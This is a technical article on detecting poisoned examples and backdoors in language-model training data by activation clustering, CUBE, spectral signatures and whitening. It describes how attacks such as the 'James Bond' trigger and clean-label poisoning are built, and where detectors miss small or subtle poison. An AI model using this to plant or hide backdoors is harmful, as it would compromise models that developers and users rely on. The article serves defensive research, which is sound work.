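# Detecting poisoned examples in language-model training data with clustering, tensor decomposition and influence scores

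## What poisoned training examples are and what a detector must do

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model does something its developer never intended. These added or altered examples are called poisoned examples. With language models, the attacker usually aims to create a backdoor, sometimes called a trojan. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains the trigger, which is a particular word, phrase, style or topic. The model then produces the output the attacker wants, called the target output.

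Anyone with access to the training set can use a model to search it for poisoned examples, and there are three families of methods for doing this. Clustering methods group the examples by the values the model computes for each one, then look for a group that differs from the rest. Decomposition methods break the same values into a few main components and look for examples that weigh heavily in one of them. Influence methods start from a model behavior and estimate how much each training example contributed to it. The older methods were developed for classifiers of images and short texts, so much of the difficulty is in adapting them to models that write free text.

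### Fine-tuning and the people who supply the data

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that define it, often billions of them) until it predicts the next word well. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of pairs. Each pair contains an instruction, such as a request to classify a film review as positive or negative, and the response the model should give. For each pair, the training program computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

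The pairs often come from strangers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source data sets, and that OpenAI's InstructGPT used prompts customers had typed into its website. Developers also download data sets from public repositories such as Hugging Face, or buy them from vendors and contractors. Even more people can contribute to pretraining data, since anyone can put a page on the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites work showing that poisoned pages can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines.

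In the usual threat model, the attacker can only add a few training examples. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) adopt a version of this model for fine-tuning in *PoisonForge*, where the attacker can insert pairs but cannot change the starting model's parameters, the training algorithm or the order of the data. The defender has the whole training set and can run models on it. However, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, defenders typically know neither the form of the trigger nor which examples carry it. The training set may also contain no poisoned examples.

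A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to change a model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents in which a trigger string preceded gibberish. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when given 250 such documents, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In both pretraining and fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the poison rate, which is the share of the training set that is poisoned.

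### The "James Bond" attack

Wan and colleagues tried to make a model treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model that is small and old by present standards, on ten data sets of about 500 examples each. Half of the data sets were for classifying the sentiment of a text, and half were for classifying whether a text was toxic. They put poisoned examples in five of the ten. The trigger was the phrase "James Bond", and the target output was the positive label, which was "positive" for a review and "not toxic" for a comment.

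They chose the examples by reasoning from a much simpler model, which gives each phrase a weight and adds up the weights of the phrases in a text to get a total $s$. It then gives the label "positive" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If "James Bond" occurs $x$ times in a training text labelled "positive", the derivative of the loss with respect to the phrase's weight is $-x/(1+e^{s})$, so training raises the weight. For a text that contains the phrase twice, the derivative is about -0.09 if the model already scores the text as strongly positive ($s = 3$) and about -1.9 if it scores the text as strongly negative ($s = -3$), so the second text raises the weight about twenty times as much.

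An example's per-example gradient is the full list of such derivatives, one for every parameter, computed on that example alone. Training on the example would push the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. Only one entry matters in the toy case, but a real model's gradient is so long that gradient-based detectors have to shorten it.

Dirty-label poisoned examples have wrong labels, such as a scathing text about James Bond marked "positive". They should have a stronger effect on the model than correctly labelled ones, but a person who reads one can see that the label is false. Clean-label examples have correct labels, but the attacker chooses texts that are only just positive, such as a review that finds the characters "a bit bland, but James Bond saved it". No single clean-label example contains an error, so relabelling the data by hand would change nothing.

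Wan and colleagues tested the poisoned models on thirteen classification tasks not used in training. They inserted the trigger phrase into texts labelled negative and counted how often a model called them positive. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which a model gives the target output, in this case "positive". It averaged 92.8% with 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples, a poison rate of about 2%. With correctly labelled ones, it was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on texts without the phrase did not fall, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would not have noticed the attack.

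### From labels to free text

Poisoned examples are easier to look for in a classifier because, if the attack works, they all sit in the class the attacker is targeting. They are there for a different reason from the other examples in that class, and the difference should show in the activations. An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector of numbers that a model computes inside one of its layers for an input. In a layer with just three numbers, an honest rave might give (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) and a scathing Bond review marked "positive" might give (0.1, 0.8, 0.9), because the last number has come to register the trigger phrase. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the same principle applies. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Their method separates the examples by class, then looks inside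 each class for two groups where there should be one.

Free-text generation has no classes. The response to "write a poem about autumn" does not share a category with five hundred other responses, and a training set for an assistant mixes poems with translations, summaries and code. If a detector treats the whole set as a single class, the ordinary differences between tasks may well be larger than the difference the poison makes. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, describe a related obstacle. Many older defences rely on a classifier's short list of scores, one per class, but a generative model produces a score for every word in its vocabulary at each step of the response.

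The target output is also harder to identify. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues paired inputs that mentioned the trigger phrase with responses that only repeated it, across many kinds of task. The poisoned model did not reliably repeat the phrase. Its answers to triggered inputs were often fragments, two characters long on average, compared with about 27 for an unpoisoned model. A detector that searched the training responses for such fragments would therefore have looked for the wrong output.

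Fixed phrases like "James Bond" are now only one kind of trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers, 27 of which work with concepts, such as a topic or a style of writing. Li and colleagues list triggers that include single words, whole sentences, themes, the order in which two languages appear in a prompt, and the user writing in German. If the model is an agent that uses tools, the trigger can be in an invisible element of a web page and the target output can be an action. Li and colleagues describe one such attack in which mainstream safety tools passed every sample in the poisoned data.

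Some attacks don't need a planted trigger. In *PoisonForge*, the task itself is the trigger. For example, the attacker supplies poems that all mention one country, and the trained model then mentions that country in its own poems but not in other outputs. Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones gave a success rate above 70% on 11 of 12 models, in the configuration to which each model was most vulnerable. The average over all configurations was 38.8%.

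### A score for every example, and a cut-off

Whatever the attack, a detector gives each training example a score for how suspicious it is, and then someone chooses a cut-off above which examples are flagged. Clustering methods also fit this description, but their scores are only 0 and 1, and someone chooses which cluster to flag instead of choosing a cut-off. The flag budget is the number of examples that a detector may flag, either for removal or for a person to read.

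Wan and colleagues tried about the simplest score there is, the loss. A model partway through training should still find the wrongly labelled Bond reviews surprising. They trained on the poisoned set for two epochs (two passes through the data), ranked all the examples by loss and removed them from the top. Taking out 6.3% of the set removed half of the poisoned examples. On a set of roughly 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned, that means about 315 flagged, of which 50 were poisoned. Three measures describe the result:

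- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned: 50 of 315, or 16%.
- Recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which comes to 24% here and stays low if either one is low.

Retraining without the flagged examples reduced the attack success rate to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. Half the poisoned examples were still in the training set, and the attack still partly worked. Precision falls further at lower poison rates because there are more clean examples to flag by mistake.

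The same score can be useless a little later in training. After six epochs the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and Wan and colleagues would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half of them. That is a precision of just under 2%, about what random selection would give.

### What each family needs

Detection methods differ in what they require of the defender as well as in how well they work. All of them need a model to run the examples through, and several need one already trained on the suspect data. This requires a preliminary training run, and the resulting model may be poisoned, which does no harm as long as nobody deploys it. Activation clustering needs such a model, and so does the method Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Their method scores each example by how far it lies along the main direction in which the activations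 of its class vary, and it needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove. The gradient method of Wu and colleagues avoids the preliminary training run, but it assumes the poisoned examples form the smaller of two clusters.

Tensor decomposition is the least settled of the techniques for detecting poisoned examples. A tensor is an array of numbers with three or more indices, for example one for the training example, one for the layer and one for the position within the layer. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) decomposed activations to judge whether finished image classifiers were backdoored, and they needed hundreds of other models already known to be clean or backdoored for comparison. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) applies tensor decomposition to single prompts, to distinguish attempts to talk a language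 model out of its safety rules from harmless requests. That is closer to screening training examples, but the paper describes the work as preliminary.

Influence methods require a set of outputs or examples on which to measure each training example's influence. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, start from a small set of known bad outputs or known unsafe examples and rank the training set by how strongly each example pushes the model towards them. In one experiment, they searched for 97 unsafe examples among more than 41,000 others. This method suits an investigation after something has gone wrong, but a defender who has found no bad outputs or unsafe examples cannot use it. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, avoid this problem for models that summarise documents by measuring each training example's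 influence on about 1,000 clean documents. They suggest that a defender without clean documents can instead use the training examples with the lowest influence, which assumes that the poisoned ones score high.

| Family | Method | Model trained on the suspect data? | Known bad output? | Trusted clean data? | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Activations (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | No | No, but useful for setting a threshold | Class labels |
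| Clustering | Gradients (Wu and colleagues) | No | No | No | Poisoned examples in the minority |
| Decomposition | Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Class labels, upper bound on the number of poisoned examples |
| Decomposition | Tensors, for judging models (Hossain and Oates) | The finished model under test | No | Example inputs | Models known to be clean or backdoored |
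| Influence | From bad outputs (Pan and colleagues) | A model that gives access to its gradients | Yes, or known unsafe examples | No | A number of examples to remove |
| Influence | From clean documents (Thota and Nilizadeh) | Yes | No | About 1,000 documents | Checks for sentiment, toxicity and the like |

Researchers mostly use the older of these methods as baselines, which are known methods run on the same data as a new one for comparison. A precision of 95% is impressive if the standard methods reach 20%, but not if they reach 94%. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for example, existing gradient-based methods did poorly at tracing a bad response to its source among 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, while the new method came close to 100% precision. Activation clustering is a natural choice of baseline because it is simple and Chen and colleagues released it in a public toolbox from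 IBM.

The value of a comparison with a baseline depends on how well the baseline suits the task. Hossain and Oates used activation clustering as a baseline for deciding whether whole models were backdoored, and it was right 54 to 66% of the time, not far above chance. Chen and colleagues had designed the method to find poisoned examples within a training set, and this accuracy figure doesn't measure how well it does that.

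## Clustering a model's internal activations

Activation clustering starts with an ordinary training run on the suspect data, poison included. The defender then examines what the trained classifier computes for each training example. Chen and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Train the classifier on the whole suspect data set.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activation of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
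3. Sort the activations by class.
4. Shorten each activation to about ten numbers.
5. Divide each class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
6. Judge whether either cluster is poisoned.

The shortening matters because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, and with thousands of dimensions a point's near and far neighbours can be almost equally far away. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary independently. It worked better than the more common principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Keeping six, ten or fourteen components gave about the same results. On images of handwritten digits, detection also improved when they used only the last layer, probably because early layers respond to simple features that have little to do with the poison.

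### K-means on ten examples

K-means looks for the division of the examples into clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$ that makes the following sum as small as possible, where $\mu_j$ is the mean of cluster $C_j$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x-\mu_j \rVert^2$$

K-means with two clusters tries to minimise the total squared distance of the examples from the centre of their own cluster. The usual algorithm picks two starting centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

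Suppose each activation in some class is a single number. Eight clean examples have the values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and two poisoned ones have 2.0 and 2.1. With all ten in one cluster, the sum of squared distances to the cluster mean is 6.13. Putting the two poisoned examples in a separate cluster reduces the sum to 0.045, and any other division into two clusters gives a much larger sum.

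Without the poisoned examples, k-means still has to return two clusters. The best split separates the two zeros (or, equally well, the two values of 0.2) from the rest, which lowers the sum from 0.04 to 0.013. The smaller cluster then holds a quarter of the clean data, so a rule that flags any cluster with less than 35% of its class would flag it. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for IBM's released version, also warns that k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison.

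The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how well a division fits the data. For example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance from the other members of its cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the score of the whole division is the average over all examples. In the toy case it is 0.95 with the poisoned examples and 0.70 without them. The clean score is lower but still looks like good evidence of two groups, partly because the toy data have only one axis. In ten dimensions, two examples on the same side of a split can still differ in the other nine, so $a$ and $b$ come closer together and the score falls. A threshold that works in one set-up may therefore be useless in another.

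### Deciding which cluster is poisoned

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging clusters: relative size, silhouette score, and retraining. They tested each on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. Seven classes came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and two from LISA (traffic signs). The tenth was negative film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. To poison it, they added positive reviews that ended in "travelerthehorse" and labeled them "negative".

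Comparing the sizes of the two clusters is the test that takes the least computation. The smaller cluster held 9 to 29% of the examples in poisoned classes and 30 to 47% in clean ones. A limit between 29 and 30% would have separated them perfectly, but a defender couldn't have known that in advance and would have had to guess the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned. Guessing high to be cautious flags clean classes.

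Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette score threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when there is no trusted data to set it with. In their own results, a threshold of 0.10 would have flagged three of the ten clean classes, which scored 0.11, and a threshold of 0.15 would have missed three of the ten poisoned classes. LISA's warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, so even comparing the score with that of a clean copy of the class would not have revealed the poison.

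To test a suspect cluster by retraining, the defender removes it, trains a new model on the remaining data, and uses that model to classify the removed examples. The defender then divides the number of examples that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label. If the ratio is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned, and the other label is the class the attacker took the examples from. Otherwise, the cluster is probably clean. The test made no mistakes on these classes, with ratios of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. In the film reviews, the new model classified 95% of the removed poisoned cluster as positive.

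This test requires another training run, and it relies on poisoned examples having wrong labels. It would probably miss clean-label poisoned examples, since a model trained without them would still give most of them the label they came with.

A person can also look at the clusters. Chen and colleagues extracted the main topics from each cluster of negative reviews. The topics for the larger cluster, with 4,798 reviews, included words like "bad" and "dull". Those for the smaller cluster, with 479 reviews, included "good", "fun" and the trigger.

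### Why the original results were so good

Chen and colleagues found nearly all the poisoned examples with these methods. F1 was 99.96% on the digits with 10% of each class poisoned, and 100% on the traffic signs and the film reviews. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits instead of the activations gave an F1 of only 15.8%, so detection depended on what the network had learned.

They also tested whether natural variety within a class would interfere with the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. K-means separated the poison with an F1 of 99.7%, rather than splitting the class by digit. They argue that a poisoned 4 still produces activations much like those of other 4s, because the network had to learn to tell 4s from 7s, which had different labels. It never had to learn to tell 7s from 8s, which shared a label.

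The explanation covers attacks in which the attacker relabels examples from one class as another. All of Chen and colleagues' attacks were of this kind, and each used a conspicuous trigger. The explanation also assumes that the training task gives the network no reason to separate members of the same class, which is a reasonable assumption for a classifier but a poor one for a language model.

### CUBE and clusters of any number

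*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUBE, a version for text that does not fix the number of clusters at two. CUBE also begins by training a model on the suspect data and collecting the last hidden states. It then reduces each one to ten numbers with UMAP, which tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours near it, and groups them with HDBSCAN. For each label, CUBE keeps only the examples in the largest cluster.

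HDBSCAN finds regions where examples lie close together, separated by emptier ones. In the toy case, neighbouring clean values are never more than 0.1 apart, while the gap between the clean and the poisoned values is 1.8. Linking any two examples less than 0.5 apart therefore splits the ten examples into two groups. Without the poisoned examples, the remaining eight form a single group, so this rule raises no false alarm.

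The choice of 0.5 was easy there, but real data are denser in some places than in others. HDBSCAN therefore works through all the possible distances:

1. For each example, it finds the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance, which is large where examples are sparse.
2. It defines the distance between two examples as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated examples further away.
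3. It links examples at a large distance, then lowers the distance gradually and records where groups break apart. A fragment below a minimum size counts as stray examples, not as a new cluster.
4. It keeps the clusters that survive over the widest range of densities and labels the remaining examples as noise.

The defender no longer chooses the number of clusters but still has to choose the minimum cluster size, which can determine whether a small group of poisoned examples counts as a cluster.

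Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on SST-2, a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The model under attack was BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They compared CUBE with a filter that removed every poisoned example and no clean ones.

| Trigger | Attack success rate, no defence | After CUBE | After a perfect filter |
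|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| The sentence "I watch this 3D movie" | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| A fixed grammatical structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Biblical style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

The rates in the last column are well above zero because even an unpoisoned classifier misclassifies some triggered texts. CUBE did better than the perfect filter on biblical style, which suggests that differences of several points are partly noise. Four other defences left the attack success rate above 80% for both grammar and style, mainly because they look for suspicious words and these triggers contain none. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 90%.

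These figures describe the retrained classifier's behavior. They don't show how many clean examples CUBE discarded, and a two-class classifier may lose much of its training data with little loss of accuracy.

### From classifiers to generative models

Wu and colleagues adapted CUBE to generative models as a baseline for their own gradient method. They fine-tuned a language model on poisoned question-and-answer data for one epoch, took the last hidden state for each example, clustered these vectors, discarded the outliers, and fine-tuned again on the rest. On one data set of 5,000 examples, the filtering alone took nearly half as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

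CUBE caught all the poisoned examples on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, but it also raised many false alarms, and some of its results on a similar model, Vicuna-7B, were worse. One data set had 3,401 questions, of which 340 were poisoned with rare words. Judging from the reported recall and F1, CUBE caught 339 of the 340 but flagged about 2,400 examples in total, or 72% of the data. Its precision was therefore 14%, compared with 10% for flagging examples at random.

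The silhouette score for this division was slightly negative, so a defender would have seen that something was wrong. But with Llama-2-7B on another data set, the scores were between 0.50 and 0.65, far above Chen and colleagues' threshold, even though about three in four flagged examples were clean. This can happen because the silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are, and clean examples can form distinct clusters too.

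### Too many poisoned examples, or too few

CUBE and the relative-size rule both discard the smaller group, so they go wrong if most of the examples are poisoned. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared CUBE with its own method on four question-answering data sets, and CUBE's F1 fell to 50% or less at poison rates above 50%. This weakness applies to each class separately, so an attacker doesn't need to poison half of the whole data set, which few could do if it is large. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned examples to a set of 5,000 and gives them all a rare label that only 80 clean examples have, most of the examples with that label are poisoned.

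Very small numbers are the likelier problem, and for k-means it is possible to work out how small. Suppose a class contains $n$ clean examples in two natural groups of equal size, with centres a distance $D$ apart. It also contains $m$ poisoned examples, far fewer than $n$, at a distance $P$ from the clean average and in a different direction. Separating the natural groups lowers the k-means sum by about $nD^2/4$. Separating the poisoned examples lowers it by about $mP^2$. K-means prefers the larger reduction, so it isolates the poison only if

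$$\frac{P}{D} > \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

For k-means to separate the poisoned examples, $P$ must be at least 1.6 times $D$ when there is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, 5 times $D$ when there is one for every hundred, and about 16 times $D$ when there is one for every thousand. Otherwise k-means returns the two natural groups, with the poisoned examples inside them.

HDBSCAN avoids this problem because it doesn't add up squared distances, but it needs enough poisoned examples to form a dense region. If there are fewer than the minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN may label them as noise, and CUBE would then discard them along with the clean examples labelled as noise. If they lie close enough to the main cluster, CUBE keeps them. Zhao and colleagues found that CUBE performed poorly at low poison rates, gave unstable results on small data sets and could not run on the smallest.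 In the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues, the planted documents were so rare that clustering a random sample of the data is unlikely to find them.

### Poisoned examples that do not stand apart

Clustering also requires the poisoned examples to have similar activations. This is usually reasonable to expect, because they share a trigger and a target output. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) relies on this similarity to reconstruct the trigger, by looking for words or grammatical structures that occur unusually often in the examples CUBE flags. The paper gives no precision or recall for the flagged examples, so its results are evidence for the whole procedure and not for CUBE alone.

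Subtle triggers can make poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an attack on small colour photographs with a single-pixel trigger, where poisoned and clean images overlap in the last layer. On Cui and colleagues' film reviews, the attack with a grammatical trigger had the highest success rate after CUBE, 13 points above the rate with a perfect filter. But on their set of toxic comments, CUBE cut the grammatical attack's success rate to 10.5% and left the rare-word attack's at 100%, so a conspicuous trigger does not guarantee a separate cluster. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports both missed poison and false alarms when attacks on code models use no explicit trigger.

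If two attackers use unrelated triggers and outputs, their poisoned examples may form two separate clusters. K-means with two clusters then can't put each attack and the clean data in its own cluster. CUBE can handle this case because it discards every cluster but the largest.

### Clean data with clusters of its own

The most harmful assumption in clustering activations is that clean examples form one large group. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also included images with a trigger. Many of the clean sets scored as high as the sets with triggers. The triggers exploited weaknesses left by ordinary training, so the comparison did not test poisoned training data, but it shows that clean images alone can produce a high score.

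In the most direct test for language models, Zhao and colleagues gave CUBE four unpoisoned question-answering data sets as a control and counted how many examples it kept. It kept 73.4% on average, with 91.2% of one set but only 56.8% of CoQA, in which the questions form conversations about a passage. On 5,000 examples, the CoQA rate would mean discarding about 2,160 clean ones. A defender who saw only the size of the discarded group might conclude that the data had been heavily poisoned.

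Chen and colleagues' merged digits help to explain the difference. Their classifier could treat 7, 8 and 9 alike because it had to give them the same label. A language model has to answer a question about a date differently from a question about a person, so its hidden states for the two differ even when no example is poisoned. This makes $D$ large in the k-means calculation, and the poison has to lie much further away to stand out.

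### What can take the place of labels

Splitting the data by class removes most of this natural variation before clustering. For free text, a defender can use a few substitutes for class labels, but none work as well.

Wu and colleagues' version of CUBE uses no substitute for class labels. It raised many false alarms even though each of their data sets contained only one kind of task, giving short answers to factual questions. A data set that mixes tasks would probably be harder. If the defender knows which task or source each example came from, they can cluster within each one, which is the nearest equivalent to clustering within a class. This helps if the attacker poisoned only a small part of a task. If all the examples from one source are poisoned, that group has no clean examples to compare them with.

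Clustering can also be applied to the text of the responses. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first select responses that differ sharply from those of a separate reference model. They turn each selected response into a list of word weights, with high values for words that are frequent in that response but rare in the others, and apply k-means to the lists. They add clusters, up to ten, until another one no longer reduces the distances within clusters much. They treat the most spread-out cluster as clean and the tighter ones as poisoned, because responses containing the same malicious sentence resemble one another more than clean ones do.

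This rule treats tight clusters, rather than small ones, as the sign of poisoning, so it doesn't require poisoned examples to be a minority. But clean responses can also form tight clusters. An assistant's training set may contain hundreds of nearly identical refusals, and the rule could flag them all unless the reference model's refusals are worded similarly.

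## Ranking examples along the main direction of variation

Clustering methods put each example in a group and then need a rule for which group to discard. Tran and colleagues skip the grouping and rank the examples. They look for a spectral signature, the trace that poisoned examples leave in the main direction in which the activations vary. Like activation clustering, their method starts with a classifier trained on the suspect data and handles each class separately:

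1. Record an activation for every example in the class, from one of the network's later layers.
2. Subtract the class average from each activation, which centres the data on zero.
3. Find the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
4. Project each activation onto that direction and square the result. This is the example's score.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned examples.
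6. Retrain from scratch on the remaining data.

The squaring is there because the poisoned examples could lie at either end of the direction.

### The singular value decomposition

Step 3 uses the singular value decomposition. Let $M$ be a matrix with one row for each centred activation and one column for each feature, meaning each position in the activation. The decomposition writes $M$ as a sum of simple patterns:

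$$M=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $v_k$ is a direction in the space of features, $u_k$ lists how strongly each example follows that direction, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the size of the pattern. The directions are at right angles to one another, and the largest pattern comes first. As Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove, no other single pattern comes closer to $M$ than the first one does. For centred data, $v_1$ is also the direction of greatest variance, so principal component analysis finds the same direction. (Tensors need a different decomposition.)

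Suppose a class has four clean examples with activations (0, 1), (0, -1), (0, 1) and (0, -1), and one poisoned example with activation (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). After centring, the first coordinate is -1 for each clean example and 4 for the poisoned one. The variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.8 along the second, so $v_1$ is the first axis. The clean examples score 1 each and the poisoned example scores 16.

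### Why the poison creates a direction of its own

The method works if the poisoned examples add enough variance to determine the leading direction. Let $e$ be the poison rate within the class, and let $d$ be the shift from the average clean activation to the average poisoned one. The overall average lies a fraction $e$ of the way along this shift, so relative to that average, the clean examples are centred at $-ed$ and the poisoned ones at $(1-e)d$.

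The covariance matrix records the variance in every direction. If $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances within the clean and poisoned groups, the covariance of the whole class is

$$(1-e)\left(\Sigma_c+e^2dd^\top\right)+e\left(\Sigma_p+(1-e)^2dd^\top\right)=(1-e)\Sigma_c+e\Sigma_p+e(1-e)\,dd^\top$$

The poison adds the last term, which raises the variance along $d$ by $e(1-e)\lVert d\rVert^2$ and does not change the variance perpendicular to $d$. In the five-example case, $e$ is 0.2 and $d$ has length 5, so the increase is $0.2\times0.8\times25=4$, the variance found above.

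If the shift has length 6 and both groups have variance 1 in every direction, a poison rate of 5% adds a variance of $0.05\times0.95\times36=1.71$ along $d$. The total variance along $d is then 2.71, compared with 1 in any perpendicular direction, so $d$ is the leading direction. A poisoned example scores 33.5 on average and a clean one 1.1. With 1,000 examples, the method would remove 75 and catch nearly all 50 poisoned ones, for a precision of 67%.

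At a poison rate of 0.5%, the poisoned examples are just as far from the clean ones, but the extra variance is only 0.18. If the clean examples also differ by topic, with a variance of 1.5 along the topic direction, that direction becomes the leading one. The method then ranks examples by topic and finds poisoned examples about as often as random selection would. In this example, the poison rate has to reach 1.4% before $d$ becomes the leading direction.

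Very little natural variety is enough to hide the poison this way. Two equally common topics with centres a distance $D$ apart add a variance of $D^2/4$, so topics only 1.4 apart produce the variance of 1.5. K-means has the same weakness. A training set that mixes tasks is likely to have several directions with far more variance than this.

### How much data the method needs

The calculation so far assumes that the defender knows the true covariance. In practice they estimate it from the examples, and with thousands of features, chance alone makes some directions look more variable than others. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classical threshold for normally distributed data with variance 1 in every direction except the leading one. With $p$ features and $n$ examples, both large, the extra variance along the leading direction has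 to exceed $\sqrt{p/n}$. Below that, the estimated leading direction is nearly perpendicular to the true one.

With 4,096 features and 5,000 examples, the threshold is 0.91. At 5% poison, the extra variance of 1.71 is above the threshold, but the estimated direction would still be about 46 degrees away from $d$. At 0.5% poison, the extra variance is 0.18, which is below the threshold even without a competing topic direction. Lowering the threshold to that level would take about 128,000 examples.

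Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and $\lVert d\rVert^2\ge 6\sigma^2/e$, then some cut-off on the projection has less than a share $e$ of the clean examples above it and less than a share $e$ of the poisoned ones below it. With a variance of 1, this requires a shift of about 11 at 5% poison and about 35 at 0.5%. The result holds for any distributions within the variance limit, including unfavourable ones, so the shift of 6 can work at 5% without meeting the condition. Even when the condition holds, nearly half of the examples above the cut-off could be clean.

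### The original results

Tran and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They put a small mark on 250 or 500 photographs from one class and added them to the training set labelled as another class. Before filtering, the success rates of the eight attacks they highlight ranged from 74% to 99.9%.

With 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most seven. With 250, it missed none in four of the attacks and 7, 10, 24 and 57 in the other four. After retraining, every attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, even when 57 poisoned images remained, probably because that was too few to plant the backdoor.

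The precision was much lower than one might expect from these figures. The procedure removes examples from every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. With an assumed maximum of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so the precision is below 7%. CIFAR-10 is large enough to lose this many images, but a small fine-tuning set may not be.

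The method did not find the poison when applied to the raw pixels. In the trained network, when Tran and colleagues added marked cars to one class of cats, the largest singular value for that class rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. When they merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added marked cars to it, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight trials, much as k-means had separated the poison from Chen and colleagues' merged digits.

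### SPECTRE and the covariance of the clean data

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the poison often lies in a direction where clean examples vary little, so ranking along the leading direction misses it. To address this, they whiten the data, rescaling it so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction.

In the example with 0.5% poison, whitening divides the projections along the topic direction by $\sqrt{1.5}$, which reduces the variance there from 1.5 to 1. The variance along $d$ stays at 1.18, so $d$ becomes the leading direction. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and the activations have already been reduced to 100 dimensions. Removing the 75 highest-scoring examples would catch fewer than one poisoned example on average before whitening and nearly all 50 after it.

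Whitening helps more when the clean variance along $d$ is small. If that variance is 0.1 and the shift has length 2, then 5% poison adds only 0.19, for a total of 0.29, which is less than the variance along any direction with variance 1. Whitening scales the clean variance along $d$ to 1 and the length of the shift to 6.3, so the poison adds 1.9.

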